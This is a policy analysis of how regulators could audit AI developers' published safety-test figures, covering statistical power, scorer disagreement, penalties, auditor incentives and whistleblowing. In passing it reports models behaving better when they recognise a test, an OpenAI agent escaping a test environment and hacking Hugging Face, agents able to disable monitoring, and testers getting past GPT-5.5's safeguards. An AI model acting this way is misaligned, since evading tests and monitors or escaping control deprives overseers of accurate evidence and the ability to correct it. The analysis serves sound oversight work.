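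Near-identical prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because a model that handles one safely will probably handle the rest safely. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 3% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 99 independent cases without a failure. The study had only 91 tasks of the relevant type, so it couldn't have ruled out that rate with 95% confidence even if the model had passed them all.

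An auditor can save effort by deciding how many prompts to run as the test proceeds. AISI offers an open-source tool that keeps testing where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

### When scorers disagree

Some tests give nearly the same result every time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* sampled 312 coding-test results to check again. Eleven could not be reproduced under the baseline conditions and 20 were unusable for other reasons, but the verdict stayed the same for all of the remaining 281.

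Results are less stable when somebody has to decide whether an answer was harmful or a task was done properly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) scored 2,160 attempts at customer-service tasks with both the test's built-in rules and an AI judge. The two methods gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of the attempts. When the judge scored an attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a developer and an auditor who use the same judge could agree almost perfectly on a figure that another reasonable scorer would reject.

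*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated scorers for harmful answers, which on average flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same models' responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were much more consistent on violence and extremism than on what it calls operational misuse.

Other studies found much closer agreement. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), one pair of AI judges gave the same score 96.3% of the time when judging whether a response met a particular harmful goal. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) had four AI judges score 12 models and got almost the same ranking from each, with minor shifts in the absolute scores. Consistent rankings help when comparing models, but a developer's warning level is usually an absolute score, and a small shift could move a model across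 it.

If the developer and the auditor use different scorers, the auditor has to allow for the difference. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the strictest scorer flagged about 1.4 times as many responses as the most lenient, so a developer could honestly report a rate of 1% and the auditor could measure 1.4%. A cautious auditor might allow for a rate of up to 2%. The table shows how these allowances affect the chance of detecting a true rate of 3%, again using a one-sided 5% test.

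| Prompts re-run | No allowance for scorers | Honest rate may be 1.4% | Honest rate may be 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 39% | 15% |
| 500 | 93% | 73% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 60% |

If the regulator audits 5% of reports and re-runs 500 prompts each time, the penalty must be about 20 times the gain from misreporting with no allowance for differences between scorers, and 45 times the gain with an allowance of up to 2%. With the same allowance but only 200 prompts, the penalty must be 130 times the gain. Agreeing on the scorer before the test is a much easier way to improve deterrence.

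The way a developer runs the model can matter more than the scorer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a method that splits a job into pieces and combines the answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the method lowered the safety rate by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An auditor that doesn't know how the developer ran the test could therefore accuse an honest developer of misreporting.

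### What outside tests have found

It is hard to find clear cases in which an outsider repeated a developer's safety test and got a different number, partly because outsiders often can't repeat the tests. Simula found that several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card depend on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

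Outside tests more often challenge the overall impression that a model is safe. AISI's testers took about six hours to find a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and got dangerous responses to every malicious prompt they had prepared. OpenAI responded with a patch, but according to Digital Today, a configuration problem prevented the testers from confirming that it worked. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests in which GAO staff got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots.

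These tests do not audit published figures. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and examined it using five tasks. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### How firms could adapt to a known test

There is little direct evidence on how AI developers respond to audits of this kind, but researchers have simulated such audits. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, modelled a firm that reports a score in 12 rounds while an auditor checks four of them. A firm that knew which four would be checked reported honestly in those rounds, overstated its score by five percentage points in the others and never got caught. An auditor that kept the dates secret caught both of the simple strategies tested in all 30 simulations,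 usually within the first few rounds.

The simulated firm could also escape by shrinking its sample. The auditor allowed for chance with a margin of

1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

where p is the reported score and n the number of cases behind it. At a score of 50%, the margin is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A five-point overstatement stands out in the larger sample and passes in the smaller one. Burnat and Davidson suggest flagging any report with too few cases, though that would also flag honest firms that don't have many. Their firms follow fixed scripts and have no profits to maximise, so the results show which loopholes exist, but not how often companies would use them.

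*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a loophole in rules that set several limits at once. Suppose a regulator allows at most 3% harmful answers on biology and 3% on hacking. One model gives 5% on biology and none on hacking, and another does the reverse. Each fails, but a service that picks between them with equal probability gives 2.5% on both and passes, although neither model has improved. The paper proves that, when a regulator judges only by test evidence, its rules can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. A combined limit of 3% across the two rates would close this loophole, but it would also reject an honest model with 2% on each.

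Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test than in ordinary use. A re-run of the developer's test may then show the same good behaviour, leaving the detection rate for harm that appears only outside tests close to zero.

### Registered tests, full logs, hidden prompts and the released model

Selective reporting gets harder if the developer registers its tests in advance. The registration would list the tests, the number of prompts and runs, the elicitation settings, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a warning. A result missing from the system card would then be easy to notice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* proposes that every published safety score carry a stamp showing, among other things, whether the test was registered and whether the scorers were blinded.

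A developer could still try out several tests privately and register only those its model passes, or register tests that are too easy. Early results may also reveal an unexpected ability that needs more testing, so the rules would have to let developers add tests later, with a date and reason for each addition.

Full logs help with this. The developer would keep every prompt, answer and score, including those from abandoned runs. Before the regulator draws the claims to check, the developer would also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs, so that any later change could be detected. *EvalCards* (2025) sets out what a reader needs to repeat a test, including the metric and the prompts themselves. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) checks logs for 12 kinds of information, marking each as present, partial or missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a label showing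 whether the developer or an independent party reported a result.

A log can pass all these checks and still omit an entire test. To look for omitted tests, the auditor needs other evidence, such as billing records, internal messages or accounts from the staff who ran the tests. Chip records probably won't help much, because running a few hundred prompts takes so little computing that it wouldn't stand out from the company's other work.

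Hidden test sets guard against developers training a model to pass familiar prompts. The auditor writes new prompts of the same kind and compares the results. A large gap suggests that the published score overstates how safe the model is, but the new prompts may simply be harder, so the auditor must allow a wider tolerance band. The auditor could measure the difference in difficulty by first giving both sets to several other models. The new prompts also stop being secret once the auditor sends them to the developer's computers, unless the developer can't see or keep them.

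All of these checks depend on testing the right model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and another version it called "railfree", so that what the model can do can be separated from what its safeguards block. An auditor who sees only the public service may underestimate a model's abilities. Simula reports that Anthropic added a background measure that reduces performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. To connect a result to a release, the developer could lock a fingerprint of the model's parameters, filters and settings with the test logs, and the auditor could later check this fingerprint against the version customers are using. Developers change their services often, so the regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test. An auditor's level of access depends on its agreement with the developer or on the law.

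### Which claims an audit can settle

An auditor can check the claim "This version gave harmful answers to 5 of the 500 registered prompts" if it also names the scoring rule. An auditor can also check claims about how many attempts the model had or how many days the testers spent. "We ran no other tests of this kind" is also a factual claim, but verifying it requires a completeness check, and an auditor may never be sure that it is true.

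A claim that a model can't do something is harder to settle, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded, partly from information Anthropic supplied, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Re-running the 38 tasks could not confirm that conclusion, though a single success on such a project could show that it underestimated the model.

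People can disagree about what a score measures even when it is accurate. An auditor can confirm that a model scored 40% on a biology test without knowing whether that score makes it useful to a terrorist. *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds*, from Tom's Guide, describes a review of more than 440 AI benchmarks that found unclear definitions and weak analytical methods.

Giving evaluators more access doesn't always remove uncertainty. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't easily weigh it themselves.

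A claim such as "the remaining risk is acceptable" depends on forecasts and on how much risk people should tolerate, so an auditor can't mark it true or false. The auditor can check whether the cited tests took place and whether the developer left out contrary results. The auditor can also compare the published conclusion with what the developer's safety staff wrote before the launch. If the staff had called the risk unacceptable and the developer wrote in the system card that nobody had raised concerns, that statement would be false, whatever the true risk was.

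## The penalties AI developers face, against the penalties needed

An auditor who shows that a developer misreported a figure usually can't punish the developer. Penalties depend on the law, and the fines in current AI laws vary widely. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Freshfields, a law firm, reads this as the turnover of the whole corporate group, so a developer couldn't reduce the fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The American maximums are fixed sums.

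| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek it | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | January 2027 |
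| Illinois's AI safety law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | January 2027 |

The California figures come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois figures come from the enacted text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

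All four laws cover missing reports as well as false ones. The Commission can also fine a provider that answers its questions with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses it access to a model it wants to evaluate. It only has to prove negligence, not a lie. The state laws may work similarly, since good faith alone doesn't excuse an unreasonable statement.

All three state laws forbid every frontier developer from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but they fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trains a frontier model with its investors' money could publish a false safety result without risking a fine under these laws.

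The state laws also don't say what counts as one violation. If each false statement counts separately, ten in one system card could cost a developer up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois. Illinois pays its fines into a fund named for the attorney general. If the attorney general's office can spend that money, it has some of the same mixed motives as an auditor that keeps the penalties.

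### The enforcement record

Probably nobody has paid a fine under any of these laws yet. Nobody could be fined under the New York and Illinois laws in 2026. The Commission could start fining providers in August, but it has to send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it decides, so a fine by December would have been unusually quick.

California has had the most time to act. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. A developer can therefore lose control of an agent without having to report it, and the state can't fine the developer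 for not reporting it.

California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general alleges OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive and the company is a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

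The attorney general wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The deterrence condition already assumes that a developer caught lying loses the gain from the lie. With no further penalty, a lie would still be profitable on average unless it was certain to be caught.

### How large a gain the fines deter

The deterrence condition can be rearranged to give the largest gain that a penalty F deters:

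g = ad · F / (1 − ad)

With a 4% chance of being caught, as in the earlier examples, a fine can deter gains of up to one twenty-fourth of its size. The last row of the table assumes a developer with a turnover of €50 billion.

| Maximum fine | 4% chance of being caught | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $42,000 | $250,000 | $1 million | $4 million |
| $3 million | $125,000 | $750,000 | $3 million | $12 million |
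| €15 million | €625,000 | €3.75 million | €15 million | €60 million |
| €1.5 billion | €62.5 million | €375 million | €1.5 billion | €6 billion |

These are upper limits, because all four laws tie the fine to how serious the violation was. If the Commission fined a developer a tenth of the maximum, the largest gain the fine could deter would also fall to a tenth.

The state AI laws have no provision for taking back what a developer gained by lying. If the developer keeps the gain, a $1 million fine can't deter a lie worth more than $1 million, even if the state catches every liar.

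Suppose a lie is worth 10 million, in dollars or euros, to a developer, who loses that gain if caught. A $1 million fine deters the lie only if the chance of being caught is at least 91%. With a $3 million fine the chance must be at least 77%, and with a €1.5 billion fine it can be below 1%.

### What an earlier release might be worth

Outsiders can't reliably estimate what an earlier release is worth to a developer, because that depends on how many customers are waiting, what competitors are about to launch and how soon a better model will replace this one. Comparing the fines with the developer's revenue at least gives a sense of scale.

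At a 4% chance of being caught, California's fine deters gains of up to $42,000. The smallest company California can fine takes in $500 million a year, or about $57,000 an hour, so $42,000 is about 44 minutes of its revenue. The European fine grows with the company. At the same chance of being caught, it deters gains of up to 0.125% of a year's turnover, or about 11 hours' worth, provided the company is large enough for the 3% rule to apply.

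Most of that revenue would come in without the new model. Suppose the model adds 5% to the company's revenue, and the company can launch it early by lying about a test result. At a 4% chance of being caught, California's fine deters a company with $500 million in revenue only if the lie brings the launch forward by no more than 15 hours. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit is nine minutes. The European fine deters either company from lying to launch up to nine days early.

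The 5% is a guess. If the model added 20%, the nine days would fall to just over two. The costs of running the model would reduce the gain, but customers won permanently from a competitor could make it much larger. Even so, California's fine looks far too small to deter a large developer from lying about a test that could delay a launch by a week, unless lies are very likely to be discovered.

How much a developer gains by avoiding a duty is also uncertain. A developer that hides a model from the European Commission might save the cost of evaluations, incident reports and extra security. But if it does most of that work anyway, it avoids little more than paperwork and the risk of an awkward inspection.

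### Penalties other than fines

A developer that reports a false figure can face more than a fine. The last column of the table shows whether the penalty grows with the gap between the reported figure and the true one.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | How certain it is after a finding | Whether it grows with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or delayed release | The European Commission or a court | Uncertain, and probably contested | Only if the authority chooses a longer delay for a larger gap |
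| Forfeited deposit | A regulator with the legal power to demand one | Almost certain, since the regulator already has the money | Only if the rules say so |
| Personal liability of officers | A court, usually at a government's request | Low, because somebody must prove the officer's own part | Not reliably |
| Consumer-protection action | The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, usually through a court | Uncertain and slow | Loosely, through the harm to customers |
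| Damages for misled investors | A court, usually after shareholders sue | Uncertain | Loosely, through the fall in the share price |
| Loss of customers' trust | Customers | Possible only once the finding is public | Unpredictably |

A regulator can set a delay, unlike a fine, without knowing what a week's head start is worth. If a lie brings a launch forward by a week and nobody can undo that head start, a 4% chance of being caught calls for a 25-week delay to the developer's next model, while a 50% chance calls for two weeks. This assumes that a week is worth about the same for both models. A delay also hurts customers who did nothing wrong.

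Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. New York and Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, but not its test results. In Illinois, the penalty for leaving false information in the statement is $1,000 a day.

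None of the four laws requires a deposit. A deposit would help most with a developer that might be unable to pay a fine, as Ketchup Caddy was. To deter a $10 million gain at a 4% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be $240 million. If tying up that money costs 5% a year, each honest developer would lose $12 million a year, more than a liar would gain. If the chance of being caught were 50%, a $10 million deposit would be enough and would cost $500,000 a year. A bank guarantee might be cheaper for a financially sound company.

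The fines in the AI laws fall on developers, not their executives, but governments can use other laws against individuals. In June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune (2026), the state alleges that they ignored safety warnings and concealed serious risks. It is seeking civil penalties and a court order (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The allegations concern the safety of a product, not an audited figure. For a wealthy executive, being forced out might matter more than a fine. Gregg Dixon of Voltus had to accept both in the electricity case.

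The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has been conducting an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. An inquiry doesn't mean either company has broken the law. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company later violates it. The FTC is therefore a more serious threat to a developer already under such an order.

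Investors could claim much larger sums. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, and shareholders in a listed American company can sue if a false statement led them to pay too much. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price is a loss of $10 billion. Only some shareholders could claim, and they would have to prove that the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that the statement was false. The discovery of a hidden safety problem could plausibly cause such a fall, but the discovery of an understated compute figure might not affect the price at all.

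Steptoe, a law firm, lists lost goodwill among the possible consequences of breaking California's law. A bank or hospital might drop a supplier that had lied about a safety test, but many users may care more about price and performance.

The state laws allow penalties under other laws to be added to their own. Suppose a discovered lie has a 10% chance of leading to a $1 billion payment to investors. That adds $100 million to the average penalty, 100 times California's maximum fine for one violation. If a lie has a 4% chance of being caught, the largest gain from lying that the penalties can deter rises from $42,000 to $4.2 million. But the regulator doesn't control the investor payment, and a developer that plans to stay private can ignore it.

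### The case for higher fines

The calculations above are the main argument for raising the state fines. Both California and New York considered larger ones. California cut its proposed maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's analysis of SB 53, and Cooley reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Restoring the original amounts wouldn't be enough. At a 4% chance of being caught, a $10 million fine would deter only violations that gain a developer up to about $420,000, and a $30 million fine only those that gain it up to about $1.25 million.

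Fines that grow with the stakes would deter more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have set penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million hours on H100 chips at half their peak speed. If each hour costs $2, the maximum first fine would be about $11 million. For a model trained with ten times the compute, it would be $110 million, enough to deter a violation that gains the developer about $4.7 million, at a 4% chance of being caught. A fine based on turnover is larger for most big companies, and the regulator can calculate it from published accounts.

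Higher fines also reduce the number of audits needed to deter lying, as Becker argued. For a regulator with few specialists, they may be the only practical way to deter a lie that would greatly benefit a developer.

### The case against them

Larger fines give developers more reason to hide evidence. They could keep worrying results out of written messages, or skip a test whose result they would have to report. An auditor can compare a published number with the log behind it, but a skipped test leaves no log. The state can fine a developer for skipping a test that its framework requires, but if the test is optional, a larger fine for false results may just lead the developer to run fewer tests.

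Fear of disclosing problems could do similar damage among honest developers. According to Boone, California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Even if the state has good reasons to use those reports, other developers may conclude that publishing bad news gives prosecutors evidence to use against them.

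The law requires developers to publish only certain summaries, and they decide how much else to include. Suppose each published claim has a 5% chance of an audit, an audit of a true claim has a 2% chance of ending in a mistaken penalty, and the penalty is $100 million. Each claim then costs an honest developer $100,000 on average, so publishing 20 claims instead of 100 cuts its expected penalties from $10 million to $2 million. A regulator can weaken this incentive to publish less by requiring the same detailed results from every developer and punishing omissions as heavily as false numbers.

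Mistaken findings also become more harmful as fines grow. A wrongly accused developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. To guard against mistakes, the EU lets developers respond to the preliminary findings, and its Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But a developer may lose customers before it wins an appeal.

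These objections apply less to facts that a developer can count or look up, such as how many tokens it trained on or how many harmful answers it recorded. An auditor is less likely to mistake an honest error about such facts for a lie, and the developer can avoid the penalty by checking its records before it publishes. The very large fines could be limited to these facts, because a huge fine for a mistaken opinion about the remaining risk would mostly teach developers to say less.

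## Who carries out the audit, who pays, and who else may speak up

A developer can be fined for a false figure only if an auditor finds it and reports it. An auditor hired by the developer has a reason to keep quiet, because a client that gets a bad report can hire somebody else next year. Suppose a careful auditor would find 80% of the misreports in the reports it checks but, for fear of losing the contract, discloses only one in four of those it finds. The share of these misreports that is disclosed then falls from 80% to 20%. If such auditors check 5% of reports, the penalty needed to deter misreporting rises from 24 to 99 times the developer's gain from it.

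A regulator can deter an auditor from hiding violations by re-checking some of its work and withdrawing its licence if it hid one. Suppose an auditor has ten equally valuable clients and would lose one by reporting a violation. If it hides the violation, it keeps all ten unless a re-check exposes it, in which case it loses them all. The auditor therefore does better by reporting once the chance of exposure is above 10%. An auditor with only three clients has less to lose, so the chance has to be above a third. Few companies train the largest models, so specialist AI auditors will probably have few clients.

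### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year, from a private auditor whom they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They picked 233 of 473 factories at random and changed four things:

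- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors, and the team took readings there too. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

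Even if every factory in the 7% really was over the limit, the auditors exposed only about 12% of violators. So although every factory had an audit, the penalty needed to deter polluting would have been more than seven times the gain from it.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking a limit. That figure covers several pollutants. If it also held for particulates alone, the detection rate would rise to about 82%, and a penalty of roughly a fifth of the gain would be enough. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

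Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the treated group got all the changes.

There is some evidence on payment by itself. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit or when the same person had audited it before. The auditors were not randomly assigned, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

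### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangements AI developers made in late 2026 are closer to Gujarat's old system in who chooses the auditor, but not in who pays. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish its own risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what the team publishes.

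Anthropic picked METR as its evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Donations provide most of METR's funding, so it wouldn't lose a fee by writing a harsh report. But METR acknowledges that the companies it assesses have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for both research and evaluations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace.

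In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose them and agreed a scope with each. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In an earlier account of its outside testing, OpenAI described teams applying their own methods to a particular capability, which leaves them free to choose how they test but less free to choose what they test. Goodfire is a commercial company in which Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, bought a small stake in 2025.

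Neither developer has announced a random draw of evaluators, claims or dates.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside under the independence rules for accountants.

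METR's published work doesn't read like that of a captured auditor. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

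The same review shows what access to private documents can add. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, so an auditor who only re-ran the arithmetic would have had nothing to object to.

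But these disagreements had little consequence for Anthropic, so they don't show whether it would keep giving METR access after a finding that delayed an important release.

### Evaluators assigned by the state

If the law required the audit, the developer could not end it. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the largest developers. A California bill introduced on 7 December would go further by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

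California's AB 1 would have the state assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, notes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would also lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25. California's threshold would then match Europe's, so a developer that reported a compute total just below it would escape duties in both places.

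A companion bill, SB 27, deals more directly with compute figures. Developers would have to report every month how they divide their computing between research, reducing risks and serving customers, and have the figures independently verified. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the state could also limit the computing spent on frontier research. Under such a limit, a developer could gain by reporting research computing as computing used to serve customers. An auditor could at least compare the monthly totals with the number of chips.

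Neither bill is law, and Congress could block both. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the requirement. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

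The supply of auditors is still a problem. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* explains that SB 813, which the Legislature passed in 2026, would have the state set qualifications for independent verification organisations. With a list of qualified organisations in each speciality, the state could draw one at random for each developer, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But people in this field change jobs quickly. Among those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the state office that handles incident reports. A random draw stops a developer from picking a friendly auditor, but the auditor may still hope for a job there.

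### A permanent desk or a random visit

Six evaluators who each work 48 weeks a year at one company put in 288 person-weeks. Four surprise visits by three people for two weeks each take 24 person-weeks, a twelfth as much. In return for the extra time, the regulator gets people who know where the company keeps its records and can follow a model from training to release. They may hear in a meeting about an abandoned test that a visitor would have to know to ask about.

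Permanent staff can't look at everything, and colleagues may learn what they usually check. Their presence is no surprise, and neither is a visit announced in advance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses models used inside four companies during a fixed window from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A company that knows such dates could behave more carefully for a month, as American cities apparently did on days when their air monitors were running. However, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, and records from before the window would be harder to tidy up.

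Familiarity is a greater danger for permanent staff. They eat lunch with the people they assess, and after a year, reporting a serious finding may feel like a betrayal. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting by requiring the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner because models change so quickly, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

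A regulator can combine permanent evaluators with random selection. The permanent evaluators would keep up with the company's work, and a public draw each quarter would decide which claims they had to check in depth. A different, randomly drawn team would repeat a few of their checks. This second team matters most, because in Gujarat the auditors knew that someone might measure the same chimney again.

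### Keeping the developers' secrets

Developers worry about giving so many people access to their information. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. One example it gives is information on compute and training, which an auditor needs to check a compute figure.

Attackers also target outside organisations. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

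Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the developer's own equipment so that the most valuable files stay on site, although the developer may then be able to see what they open.

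Professional rules can specify when an auditor may disclose a client's confidential information. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, a 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have let AI auditors do this in a few situations, including an official inquiry by a state or federal regulator. The regulator could then see the evidence for a penalty without the developer's competitors seeing it.

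The public needs much less detail. For a compute threshold, a yes or no from the auditor on whether the developer crossed it would be enough. Redactions do more damage when the judgement is complicated. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Those terms still let a developer hide evidence, but readers will know that it was withheld.

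### What employees can add

The engineers who ran an undeclared training stage know about it, even if an auditor can't find it through re-runs. In the Ketchup Caddy case, an anonymous tip ended a fraud that MISO's tests had missed for years.

If t is the chance that an insider reports a false figure, and audits work independently of tips, the total chance of discovery is

1 − (1 − ad) · (1 − t)

With an audit rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, a 10% chance of a tip raises the chance of discovery from 4% to 13.6%. The penalty needed for deterrence falls from 24 times the gain to a little over 6 times. To get the same result from audits alone, the regulator would have to check 17% of reports instead of 5%. If no audit would find a hidden training stage, no penalty could deter a developer from hiding it without the chance of a tip. A 10% chance of a tip raises the chance of discovery from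 zero to 10%, so a penalty of nine times the gain could deter it.

A tip is more likely when more people know that a figure is false. If 20 employees know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. A developer can reduce this to 5% by letting only five people know, but a large training run needs more than five people, and those left out may become suspicious.

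Employees expose more fraud than auditors do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

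Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to notice, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

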